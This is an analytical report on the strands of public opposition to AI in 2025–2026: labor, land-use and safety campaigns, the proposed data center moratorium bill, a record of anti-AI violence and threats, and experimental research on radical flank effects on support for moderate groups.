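| Federal bill to pause data center construction | Four strands' complaints together | New and upgraded data centers | Laws on every complaint | No single strand |
| Nurses' union support for that bill | Replacement and surveillance of nurses | Data centers, as a means | Enforceable protections at work | Labor |
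| 2025 statement against superintelligence | Loss of control | AI developers | Scientific consensus on safety, public support | Safety |
| Protest over OpenAI's military work | Use of AI in war | Companies that work with the Pentagon | An end to that work | None |

### A bill that joins four strands

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez's proposed pause draws on every strand except the religious one. In a draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders cites ten remarks or plans by prominent people, most of them technology executives, to justify the pause. Six are about jobs that AI may eliminate. One is AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity, and only one is about a data center's electricity use.

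The pause would end only after Congress had passed laws on all of these subjects:

- federal approval of AI products before release
- job losses, and a public share of AI companies' wealth
- electricity bills, the climate and government subsidies
- union jobs at data centers
- the right of affected communities to reject a data center

The pause would therefore continue until every group's conditions were met, so a safety advocate who was satisfied with the approval process would still have to wait for a rule on construction apprenticeships. The long list of conditions gives many groups a reason to support the bill, but it also makes the pause hard to end, which may suit people who never want another data center.

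The bill does less to address the safety strand's concerns than Hinton's estimate might suggest. It would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training models in existing data centers. It would address foreign competition by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without similar laws.

The sponsors don't describe the danger in quite the same way either. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* quotes Sanders as calling AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race". In a press release from her office, Ocasio-Cortez refers to "the existential harm AI poses to our society", just after a complaint about electric bills. A reader could take her phrase to mean extinction, or poverty and lost work.

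### Nurses, clergy and anti-war protesters

National Nurses United's fact sheet on the bill, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), mentions polluted air, energy costs and "the future of humanity", but most of it is about hospital managers who use AI to set staffing levels, monitor nurses and replace their clinical judgment. Some nurses already have contracts that forbid such replacement, and the union wants the same protection in law. It opposes data centers as a way to apply pressure. Stopping a data center is enough for a resident who opposes it, but nurses whose hospitals keep their present software would only gain time.

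The AAUP, the professors' union, likewise endorsed the bill for the sake of "local communities and humanity" while complaining about universities' contracts with AI companies. In both cases, the sixth question is a clearer guide than the target.

The 2025 statement against superintelligence has signatories from several strands, but its only demand belongs to the safety strand. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton alongside Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. A priest may have signed because he considers building superintelligence idolatrous, but the prohibition would lapse once the public wanted superintelligence and scientists agreed that it was safe.

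*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is harder to classify. Its endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, ControlAI and PauseAI. It has 33 principles, so each group could have endorsed it for a different reason. These alliances also take organising. The Future of Life Institute, which promoted the declaration, supports a project at the Institute for Security and Technology to write teaching materials about AI for pastors and imams.

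The protest at OpenAI fits none of the five strands. On July 16, 2026, Tesla Takedown and Stop the Money Pipeline laid body bags outside the company's headquarters, with a banner naming children who had died when an American bomb hit an Iranian school. Dellinger (2026), in *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ*, reports that the groups planned similar displays at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies. The protesters object to the military using AI to choose targets, and they would still object if the AI were safe, clean, well-sited and fairly owned. Stop the Money Pipeline began as a climate campaign, so sorting protests by who takes part would wrongly put this one in the environmental strand.

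### Child safety, surveillance and war

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of disputes over AI, gives some idea of how much else the five strands leave out. The researchers collected 87 candidate cases from a database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports, and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of identifiable institutions. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, mostly because they had found further evidence.

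The researchers sorted objections by their target: a system's decisions, its design, the setting in which someone uses it, the conduct of the institution behind it, or its infrastructure. By a rough count, only ten of the 43 cases fit the five strands. Seven concern work or creative rights, two concern the danger of advanced AI and one concerns a data center. Most of the others are about unfair decisions on welfare benefits or exam grades, police use of facial recognition, or harmful chatbots. The five strands therefore leave out many kinds of complaint, though the count doesn't measure how common each one is, because Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety.

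Child safety, surveillance and war would each qualify as a strand, because each has its own complaint, target and demand:

- **Child safety:** Bereaved parents sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, after the suicide of a 14-year-old. It later stopped open-ended chats for users under 18.
- **Surveillance:** A coalition of 26 groups persuaded San Francisco to ban its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, though voters weakened the city's oversight of police technology in 2024.
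- **War:** More than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire.

A full account of the opposition therefore needs at least eight strands. The sixth sorting question also needs another option, because these opponents would be satisfied if a particular use of AI ended. Even then, the strands would overlap. For example, *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) describes religious groups whose objection to AI in nuclear weapons systems is part of a longer campaign for disarmament.

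### Do protesters know what they oppose?

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that opponents of AI often have no definite target to sort them by, because "AI" has no single meaning. People use it for chatbots, statistical methods, data centers and machines that don't exist yet. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things called AI may have little in common. Protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on chatbots' water use, and vandals in Montréal wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of a research institute.

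They also argue that the confusion helps AI companies. People who fear AI as a single, independent force make the companies' products seem more powerful and forget the managers who decided to build and sell them. Talk of extinction then draws attention away from pollution, working conditions and the use of other people's data.

The first part of the argument is right about slogans, and about polls that ask whether AI is good or bad. It is much less convincing about organised campaigns, which usually have to say what they want stopped. A zoning vote concerns a known site, and the screen actors' contract defines a Synthetic. The Sanders bill covers sites that run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts per server rack. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves call data center moratoria, strikes and copyright suits direct reactions to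 material harm, which implies that much of the opposition has a definite object.

The safety strand has more trouble here, because nobody can inspect a superintelligence. Any ban has to limit something measurable instead, such as the number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Luccioni and LaCroix think was outdated almost from the start. A treaty would need a way to revise its limits.

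Luccioni and LaCroix's claim about extinction talk is the weakest part of their argument. Company executives warn about catastrophe while raising money, but PauseAI and ControlAI want governments to prohibit what those companies are trying to build, so these groups' warnings are unlikely to be marketing. Luccioni and LaCroix also don't measure whether such warnings crowd out other complaints. Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026 even while extinction warnings were often in the news, so any crowding out must be limited.

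Their argument does show a gap in the taxonomy. Some people are angry at "AI" without a more specific complaint, and it would be a mistake to assign them to a strand. This mistake is especially likely when a lone attacker leaves behind only a few words.

### When coalitions help

Pi and colleagues sort the results of their 43 disputes into four levels:

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
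| Individual | The people harmed get relief | Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled |
| System | An institution repairs or drops the system | Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had put frontline staff too low on the vaccine list |
| Structural | Laws or wider practices change | Congress passed the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes |
| Minimal or unresolved | Little or nothing | AI companies didn't pause after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter |

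Coalitions contributed to several of the successes. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents fought a $1.5 billion data center using campaign materials from a woman in Indiana who had helped defeat a similar project. In October 2024 the town's aldermen removed data centers from the permitted land uses, which ended the plan.

The 2023 letter had thousands of signatures, but having allies wasn't enough for it to succeed. Pi and colleagues argue that coalitions work best when a harm has already happened, someone is clearly responsible, the institution has a cheap alternative and somebody can enforce the result. The letter was about a future harm and threatened the industry's main business. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers already knew how each dispute had ended when they looked for the causes. Only two of their cases, the letter and a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, come from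 the safety strand. They also credit the letter with stimulating debate about regulation, which might count as more than a minimal result.

If the explanation is right, other strands have good reason to join campaigns against data centers. Data centers are visible targets that need permits, and opposing them is popular. Jacobin cites surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March 2026 to 61% in July. The coalition behind Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) is more than twice the size of the one that wrote to Congress six months earlier. It now cites lost jobs and economic concentration as well as environmental harm.

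Coalitions also form easily around demands that require no partner to give anything up. The Future of Life Institute joined the AFL-CIO and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility in signing a statement on protecting workers, published by the Economic Policy Institute. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders and Bannon were due to share an event with the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026. Sanders and Bannon disagree about nearly everything else, but they can both support restraining AI companies without resolving those disagreements.

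### When demands collide

People who want different things after a pause can still unite to support one. A safety group could accept a clean, well-sited data center if inspectors monitored the models inside it. It might even prefer a few large sites to many small ones because they would be easier to inspect, but people living next to the large sites would still hear noise from the fans.

Unions face a sharper conflict, because some of their members build data centers. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions have partnered with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums. Jacobin reports that about 700 union workers are already building the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, which the township had tried to refuse.

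Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, told Fortune (2026) that if his members refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". He is probably right, since a survey Jacobin cites found that only about a third of data center construction is union work. But McManus also said that his members work on more than 90% of American projects, so a refusal could at least cause delays. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), Stephen Lerner calls on unions to oppose the data centers instead.

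Unions that are wary of AI may still want to keep it under agreed terms. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every autonomous truck and robotaxi. Manufacturers respond that driverless vehicles will save lives. Proof of that would address the union's argument about public safety, but its members would still lose their jobs. An AI safety advocate, by contrast, has no obvious reason to oppose a driverless truck that works well and can only drive.

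### Who gets the blame

Alliances and shared targets make it harder for outsiders to tell the strands apart, which can lead them to blame the wrong one for a crime. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the attack on Altman's home as one of two cases of violence linked to "antipathy toward data centers", but also mentions that the suspect had written about AI's risk to humanity. Readers could easily blame people who attend zoning hearings for an attack that had more to do with the safety strand's complaint.

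People can also confuse lawful protest with violence. Dellinger explains that the body bags at OpenAI weren't a threat, but the article's headline pairs them with executives who "Increasingly Fear for Their Lives". Someone who reads only the headline might mistake an anti-war protest for part of a campaign of intimidation.

A taxonomy of the strands can't show whether the public and officials will hold safety advocates responsible for attacks from other strands.

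## The record of violence and threats

Between November 2025 and November 2026, a small number of people attacked or threatened people and property in what looks like opposition to AI. News reports often list violence against people, property damage, trespass and speech together, although these are very different acts. Prosecutors have brought charges in some cases, while in others the only evidence is an anonymous note.

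| Incident | Type of act | Evidence of motive | Tie to an organisation | Legal status | Strand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged threat to OpenAI staff, November 21, 2025 | Speech | Former colleagues' account | Co-founder of Stop AI | Warrant in a separate trespass case | Safety |
| Shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home, April 6, 2026 | Violence against people | Note against data centers | Unknown | No suspect named by June | Probably land-use |
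| Firebomb at Altman's home and threats at OpenAI, April 10 | Attempted murder or property damage, disputed in court | Writings about extinction | Member of PauseAI's open chat server, no role | Not-guilty plea; hearing set for August 19 | Safety, judging by the complaint |
| Reported gunshot near Altman's home, April 12 | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Two arrests | Unknown |
| Threats at Anthropic | Speech | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
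| Threats to local officials | Speech | Anger about data center projects | Mostly unknown | Varies | Mostly land-use |
| Graffiti at Mila, Montreal, September 2026 | Damage to property | Slogan against data centers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Break-in at a site in Amsterdam, November 2026 | Trespass | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The lockdown at OpenAI

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after police received a report that a man intended to harm people there. The company told staff to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. The man was Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. According to the group, he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The member feared Kirchner might get a weapon, and the group said it had alerted the police.

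Nobody attacked OpenAI that day. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner because he had missed a hearing about Stop AI's blockades, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*, so the warrant is not evidence that he made a threat. He was still missing the following April, according to Fortune (2026), so no court had tested the allegation by then.

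This case has the closest tie to an organisation of any listed, and some of the weakest evidence of a violent crime. It also shows why it is hard to judge a group by its members. A founder of Stop AI allegedly turned against nonviolence, but its other members raised the alarm.

### The shooting in Indianapolis

Shortly after midnight on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center project in his district. Nobody was hurt. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* reports that investigators found a note reading "No Data Centers".

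The shooting best fits the land-use strand, because Gibson had influence over one local project but not over AI in general. But the note is only three words long, so its writer could have been angry about carbon emissions or AI itself. Because it is unsigned, it also doesn't show whether the writer had ever attended a meeting or joined a campaign. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology violence at the University of Bath, mentioned the shooting in a June survey of recent attacks but named no suspect.

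### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with the attack on Sam Altman's home. The fullest account of the allegations is a complaint by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos. The complaint only has to show probable cause, and Villalobos notes that it leaves out facts not needed for that.

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) states that at 3:37 a.m. on April 10, Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at two neighboring houses that Altman owns. The firebomb set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

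He was carrying a three-part document that he apparently wrote, according to Villalobos. The first part, "Your Last Warning", lists the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. In it he wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman and that anyone who urges others to kill must "lead by example". The second is about "our impending extinction" from AI. The third is a letter to Altman, in case Altman survived.

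The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes the document as an admission of attempted murder, which is a little misleading. The phrase "killed /attempted to kill" suggests that he wrote it before he knew how the attack would end, so it is a statement of intent rather than a confession. It is still strong evidence of what he meant to do, if he wrote it and was in his right mind.

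His lawyers dispute the intent. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes the public defender Diamond Ward calling the case "a property crime at best". Attempted murder requires an intent to kill, whereas a burned gate is property damage whatever the person intended. Judge Kenneth Wine nonetheless considered Moreno-Gama a danger to the public and kept him in custody.

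On May 5 he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. Associated Press (2026) reports that the state charges, which also include attempted criminal threats, carry 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges carry up to 20 years for damage by explosives and up to ten for possessing an unregistered firearm, which legally includes firebombs.

Ward said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers sought diversion in June, but according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), they weren't pursuing it by July 8. That day a judge set August 19 for the preliminary hearing, at which the court decides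 whether there is enough evidence for a trial. As of July 8, no court had found him guilty of anything.

Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a search for a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a plot, since a friend who knew nothing about the attack could have made it. A housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to him.

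### What Moreno-Gama's motive and contacts show

As far as the document shows, Moreno-Gama's complaint matches the safety strand's. He wrote about human extinction, and his targets were the people who build and finance advanced AI. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger. That would be consistent with both sides' accounts, because psychosis could change how a person acts on a belief without causing the belief.

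His known tie to an organisation is slight. By PauseAI's account, he joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI has an interest in playing down the connection, but most of these claims are specific enough for investigators to check. The group also disclosed the awkward fact that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack and stopped when colleagues realised they might be evidence.

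KRDO reports that he had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of the podcast *The Last Invention*. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) treats the remark as a fairly explicit call for violence and reports that Mangione inspired him. If so, his idea of how to respond to the danger came from a case unrelated to AI, though his ideas about the danger itself may have come from the debate on AI safety.

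None of this was clear in the first few days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures were already accusing AI's critics of inspiring the attack.

A gunshot was reported near the same property on April 12, two days after a firebomb. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, an offense that doesn't require them to have aimed at the house or known who lived there. The timing made it look like a second attempt on Altman's life, but without evidence of motive, the incident can't be attributed to any strand of opposition to AI.

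### Threats, graffiti and trespass

Threats to local officials are probably more common than attacks on executives, but they attract less attention. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, found that most violent rhetoric about data centers threatens the buildings, while local officials are often the targets of "vitriolic campaigns". Vitriol doesn't necessarily include threats, and repeatedly calling a councilwoman corrupt is usually legal, while a message promising to shoot her may be a crime. A count that includes both would be a poor measure of the danger she faces.

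There is too little public detail about the threats at Anthropic to assign them a motive or a strand.

The graffiti at Mila, the Montreal research institute, counts as both property damage and speech, because it called for burning data centers. But it is hard to classify by motive. The vandals chose a building full of researchers rather than a data center, and an environmental campaigner, an angry neighbor or someone who wants to destroy all modern technology could have written the slogan. The break-in in Amsterdam is just as hard to classify, because people enter sites illegally to protest, to steal or to prepare for sabotage.

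Stop AI's blockades are much easier to interpret because the protesters explained themselves and waited for the police. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organisers, went on trial in 2026 over the February 2025 blockade. According to Gazetteer SF, Kaufmyn faced misdemeanor charges of trespassing, unlawful assembly and obstructing business, and was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Police also jailed the group's other founder, Guido Reichstadter, for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI. None of these charges involves hurting or threatening anyone.

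### Anti-technology extremism

Some violence against AI comes from people who would oppose it under any conditions. Anti-technology extremists support violence to destroy modern technology as a system, and their movement is much older than the AI backlash. Its best-known figure is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose mail bombs killed three Americans between 1978 and 1995. He wanted industrial society to collapse, so regulating any single technology could not have satisfied him.

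Lubrano finds these views mainly in three movements. Insurrectionary anarchists form small cells that attack the state and companies directly, eco-extremists put wild nature above human life, and eco-fascists combine environmentalism with racial nationalism. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* also stresses that anti-tech extremism isn't a single ideology. According to Lubrano, all three movements see technology as a "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another. AI has become a favorite target because it seems to symbolize the whole machine.

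He sorts their grievances into three dimensions:

- **Material:** technology takes people's work, exploits them or makes society more unequal.
- **Ontological:** technology deprives people of meaning, identity and control over their own lives.
- **Existential:** technology threatens humanity, nature or civilisation.

These grievances closely resemble those of lawful opponents. A union could make the material complaint, a bishop the ontological one and PauseAI the existential one, so the grievance alone can't show who is an extremist. The sixth sorting question, about what would resolve the complaint, is more useful. Opponents in all five strands would be satisfied by something short of ending modern technology, whereas an anti-technology extremist would still object to AI that was safe, clean, well sited, fairly owned and respectful of human judgment.

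Several European attacks fit this description. In a timeline published in May, Lubrano (2026) describes how an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, France, in November 2025 and then issued a statement. On the same night as the shooting in Indianapolis, another anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, France, and cut power to arms factories. Early in 2026, the group Vulkangruppe, which had sabotaged Tesla in 2024, caused a blackout that affected thousands of people in Berlin. Police in Rome detained a man who had allegedly planned attacks under Kaczynski's influence and run an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers.

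Lubrano is less convincing when he also counts the attack on Altman as a step in the "quiet escalation" of anti-technology violence. By his own account, anti-technology extremists ultimately aim to eradicate technology, and nothing in the federal complaint shows that Moreno-Gama wanted that. He wrote about extinction from AI and listed people in the AI industry, but a person can hate AI without opposing other technology. The note in Indianapolis is even weaker evidence of a wish to destroy all technology. Lubrano's wider point, that technologists were targets long before 2026, doesn't depend on either case.

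### Why visible people become targets

Terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage has a different explanation, which doesn't require an attacker to hold an extremist ideology. AI can harm people without anyone having clearly decided to harm them, a problem Veilleux-Lepage calls the accountability gap. For example, a government's software might reject a disabled man's claim for benefits. The official who runs the office didn't make the decision, the programmers who designed the system months earlier had never heard of the man, and the company that sold it can blame the data.

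Angry people then look for someone to hold responsible. Research on political violence suggests that people are more likely to act on a grievance when they have a named target. If AI hides the real decision-makers, or there are none, people's anger may turn toward whoever or whatever is visible, such as a famous executive, a researcher, a councilman who approved a data center, or the data center itself. He also expects some danger from insiders, including workers displaced by automation and AI developers who come to believe their work is immoral.

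Veilleux-Lepage offers this as theory, drawing on history and a few early cases. He doesn't test it against a dataset or claim to predict how often attacks will happen. The two main attacks of April 2026 don't support the theory particularly well. Altman runs OpenAI and Gibson had backed the data center, so neither was a substitute for a decision-maker nobody could find. The theory would better fit a case in which someone who had lost benefits because of an algorithm attacked an unrelated AI laboratory.

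The gap may not be specific to AI, though he argues that it is. Large insurers and government departments also spread decisions among many employees, and a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation may never learn who made that decision. AI could still make such experiences more common.

His prediction about future targets is easier to test. As executives hire more guards, he expects attackers to turn to less protected people, especially local officials. The Soufan Center thinks the hostility toward officials shows this is already happening. But its evidence is mostly about rhetoric, and the shots at Gibson's home came four days before the attack on Altman, so extra security prompted by that attack can't explain them. A better test would be whether attacks on officials rise relative to attacks on executives in the years after companies increase executives' security.

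The two researchers offer different explanations, but The National (2026) reports that both caution against equating organised opposition to data centers, or calls for regulation, with anti-tech extremism.

### Why there is no reliable count

In October 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe 2026), which reviews anti-AI violence so far and compares it with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. The comparison is useful because a few incidents can't establish a trend. Some causes that inspired an early attack later produced sustained campaigns and others didn't, but the early record of both can look much the same.

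Lubrano points out that there is no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks. Many incidents are minor and go unnoticed, and others are misclassified. Even Kaczynski often appears in datasets as an environmentalist, which would make the older record of anti-technology violence look smaller than it was and the recent rise look steeper.

Anyone who starts a new database will also have to decide what to include, such as whether to count an attack on a power line that supplies a data center, a weapons factory and 10,000 homes. The HSToday article mentions the Zizians, a small group with roots in circles that worry about AI, among the causes of concern about anti-tech extremism. Prosecutors have charged people associated with the group over the deaths of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, neither of whom helped build AI. A database might include those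 deaths if it classifies attackers by their beliefs, but would leave them out if it classifies attacks by their targets.

The events of April 10 could likewise count as one incident or two, since they involved one suspect and two places. With so few serious attacks, choices like these could double a yearly total. The spread of threats is even harder to measure, because many recipients never report them, and reports probably increase after a famous attack even if threats don't.

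### How many people approve of violence

Some people online welcomed the attack on Altman. Lubrano quotes one comment that it "should be a nightly occurrence". Such comments are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of how common the view is, because people who are appalled or uninterested have less reason to post.

Polls seem to offer a better measure, and some results are alarming. In December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 17% of American voters considered the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive acceptable. The figure was 41% among voters under 30, though it is less reliable because they were a small part of the sample. In autumn 2025, 30% of Americans told a Marist poll that people may have to resort to violence to get the country back on track, up from 19% in spring 2024.

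The wording of the Marist question probably explains some of its result. A respondent who agrees that people "may have to" resort to violence could approve of it, predict it with dread, or be thinking of self-defense against a tyrant. The question also doesn't specify an act, so one respondent could have a fistfight at a protest in mind and another a murder.

*Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), by the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues, tested earlier survey findings that between 8% and 40% of Americans supported political violence. Its four survey experiments, with 4,904 people, described specific violent acts and checked whether respondents had paid attention. The median estimate of support was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in the earlier surveys. Nearly all respondents wanted the authorities to charge the attackers.

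Careless answers account for much of the difference. If one respondent in ten clicks at random on a question with two options, about half of those clicks will land on support for violence, adding five percentage points to the result. True support of 2% among everyone else would then look like about 7%. Random clicks can also count a supporter of violence as an opponent, but when hardly anyone supports it, the errors mostly push the figure up.

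Westwood's experiments were about violence between supporters of the two main parties, so the 2.9% can't be applied directly to attacks on AI companies. The Emerson result suggests that hostility to executives may be more widespread. Even 2.9% of American adults is more than seven million people, yet only a handful of people have carried out the attacks described here. Almost no one who tells a pollster that violence is acceptable ever commits any, so a rise in approval would be a poor predictor of the number of future attacks.

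## What experiments show about radicals and support for moderates

An attack can change people's opinion of lawful groups even if they disapprove of it. A voter who is appalled by the firebombing of Altman's home may think better or worse of PauseAI. Researchers have tested which is more likely by describing a radical and a moderate group from the same movement and asking people how much they support the moderates. These experiments concern animals, food and the climate, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

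### How radicals can change support for moderates

Contrast and assimilation start from the same event and then diverge:

1. An observer learns that radicals have done something extreme.
2. The observer compares the moderates with the radicals, or treats them all as one group.
3. Comparing them makes the moderates' tactics seem milder. Treating them as one group makes those tactics seem more extreme.
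4. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so the observer identifies more with moderates who seem mild and less with moderates who seem extreme.
5. The observer becomes more or less willing to support the moderates, for example by signing their petition.

Suppose a commuter thinks picketing an AI company's office is a bit excessive. After reading about people who smash the company's windows, she may decide the picketers are restrained by comparison and sign their petition. This is a positive radical flank effect, produced by contrast. Or she may decide picketers and window-smashers are the same sort of people and avoid both, which is a negative effect, produced by assimilation. She could also feel some of each, and a survey would measure only the net effect.

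If she assumes that everyone hates the window-smashers, she may also assume that the picketers are popular by comparison, and a popular group is easier to support. Simpson and colleagues found signs of this in their climate experiment, though they warn that people may just assume others share their opinions.

### The experiments of 2022

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022 paper by Simpson and colleagues as the first experimental study to focus on radical flank effects. Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of one group, a moderate one, the same for everyone and varied the description of the other. Apart from chance, any difference in how participants judged the moderates must therefore have come from what they read about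 the other group.

The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some read about a group that wanted better conditions on factory farms, and others about a group that wanted to end all use of animal products. Whichever aim the group had, its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read about People Against Cruelty to Animals, whose members sang, chanted and gave speeches outside farms and company headquarters.

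The climate experiment had 1,656 participants and used the same design. The researchers registered their predictions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, organised petitions and held peaceful demonstrations.

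In both experiments, people liked the moderates more after reading about radical tactics:

| Average rating of the moderate group | Animal rights (7-point scale): other group peaceful | Animal rights: other group radical | Climate (100-point scale): other group peaceful | Climate: other group radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.14 | 14.94 |
| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.78 | 59.02 |
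| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Willingness to act for it | not measured | not measured | 48.88 | 53.13 |

The two experiments used different scales, so a direct comparison requires dividing each change in support by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers typically vary:

- Animal rights: (5.25 − 5.01) / 1.70 ≈ 0.14
- Climate: (73.15 − 69.31) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14

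Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so 0.14 is very modest. If you picked at random one person who had read about radicals and one who had not, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if reading about radicals made no difference. A shift of that size could matter in a close referendum, but few people would notice a change in their own opinion.

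The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it used radical tactics, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. But the radical tactics didn't measurably reduce support for the wider cause in either experiment.

### Tactics mattered more than aims

Radical aims had little effect on how people viewed the moderates. In the animal rights experiment, they slightly increased people's identification with the moderate group but not their support for it. In the climate experiment, they had no significant effect on any of these measures. Simpson and colleagues suggest that outsiders pay more attention to what a group has done than to what it wants.

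Part of the difference may come from the descriptions themselves. Participants rated the radical tactics as more radical than the peaceful ones by 3.3 points out of 7 in one experiment and 46 out of 100 in the other. The gaps between the two sets of aims were only 2.3 and 26 points. More shocking aims might have had a larger effect.

This result is discouraging for PauseAI US, which hopes to act as a radical flank but obeys the law. Any effect it has as a radical flank would have to come mostly from its aims. However, the experiments measured support for a moderate group, and PauseAI US mainly wants to increase support for moderate policies. A demand for a worldwide halt could still make mandatory safety testing sound like a reasonable compromise.

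Radical tactics also raised support for the moderates less when the other group had radical aims. In the animal rights experiment, they raised it by 0.42 points if the other group had modest aims but by only 0.05 if it had radical ones. The climate experiment showed a similar but weaker pattern, with gains of 5.1 points for modest aims and 2.6 for radical ones. Chance could explain the difference in either experiment, but the pattern is worth testing again because real radicals often have radical aims.

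### What the design leaves open

Nobody in these experiments read about the moderate group alone. The results therefore show that moderates get more support beside a violent group than beside a peaceful one, but not whether they get more than they would alone.

Simpson and colleagues also warn that their method may favor contrast, because participants read about the moderates just after reading about the other group. Someone who hears about a violent group in April and a peaceful one in June may by then remember only that the movement has violent people in it. The researchers think a longer gap could therefore lead to more assimilation, but they didn't test one.

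The climate experiment did show a trace of assimilation. When the analysis accounted for the belief that other people supported the moderates, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative. Positive influences outweighed this effect overall, but they might not under different conditions.

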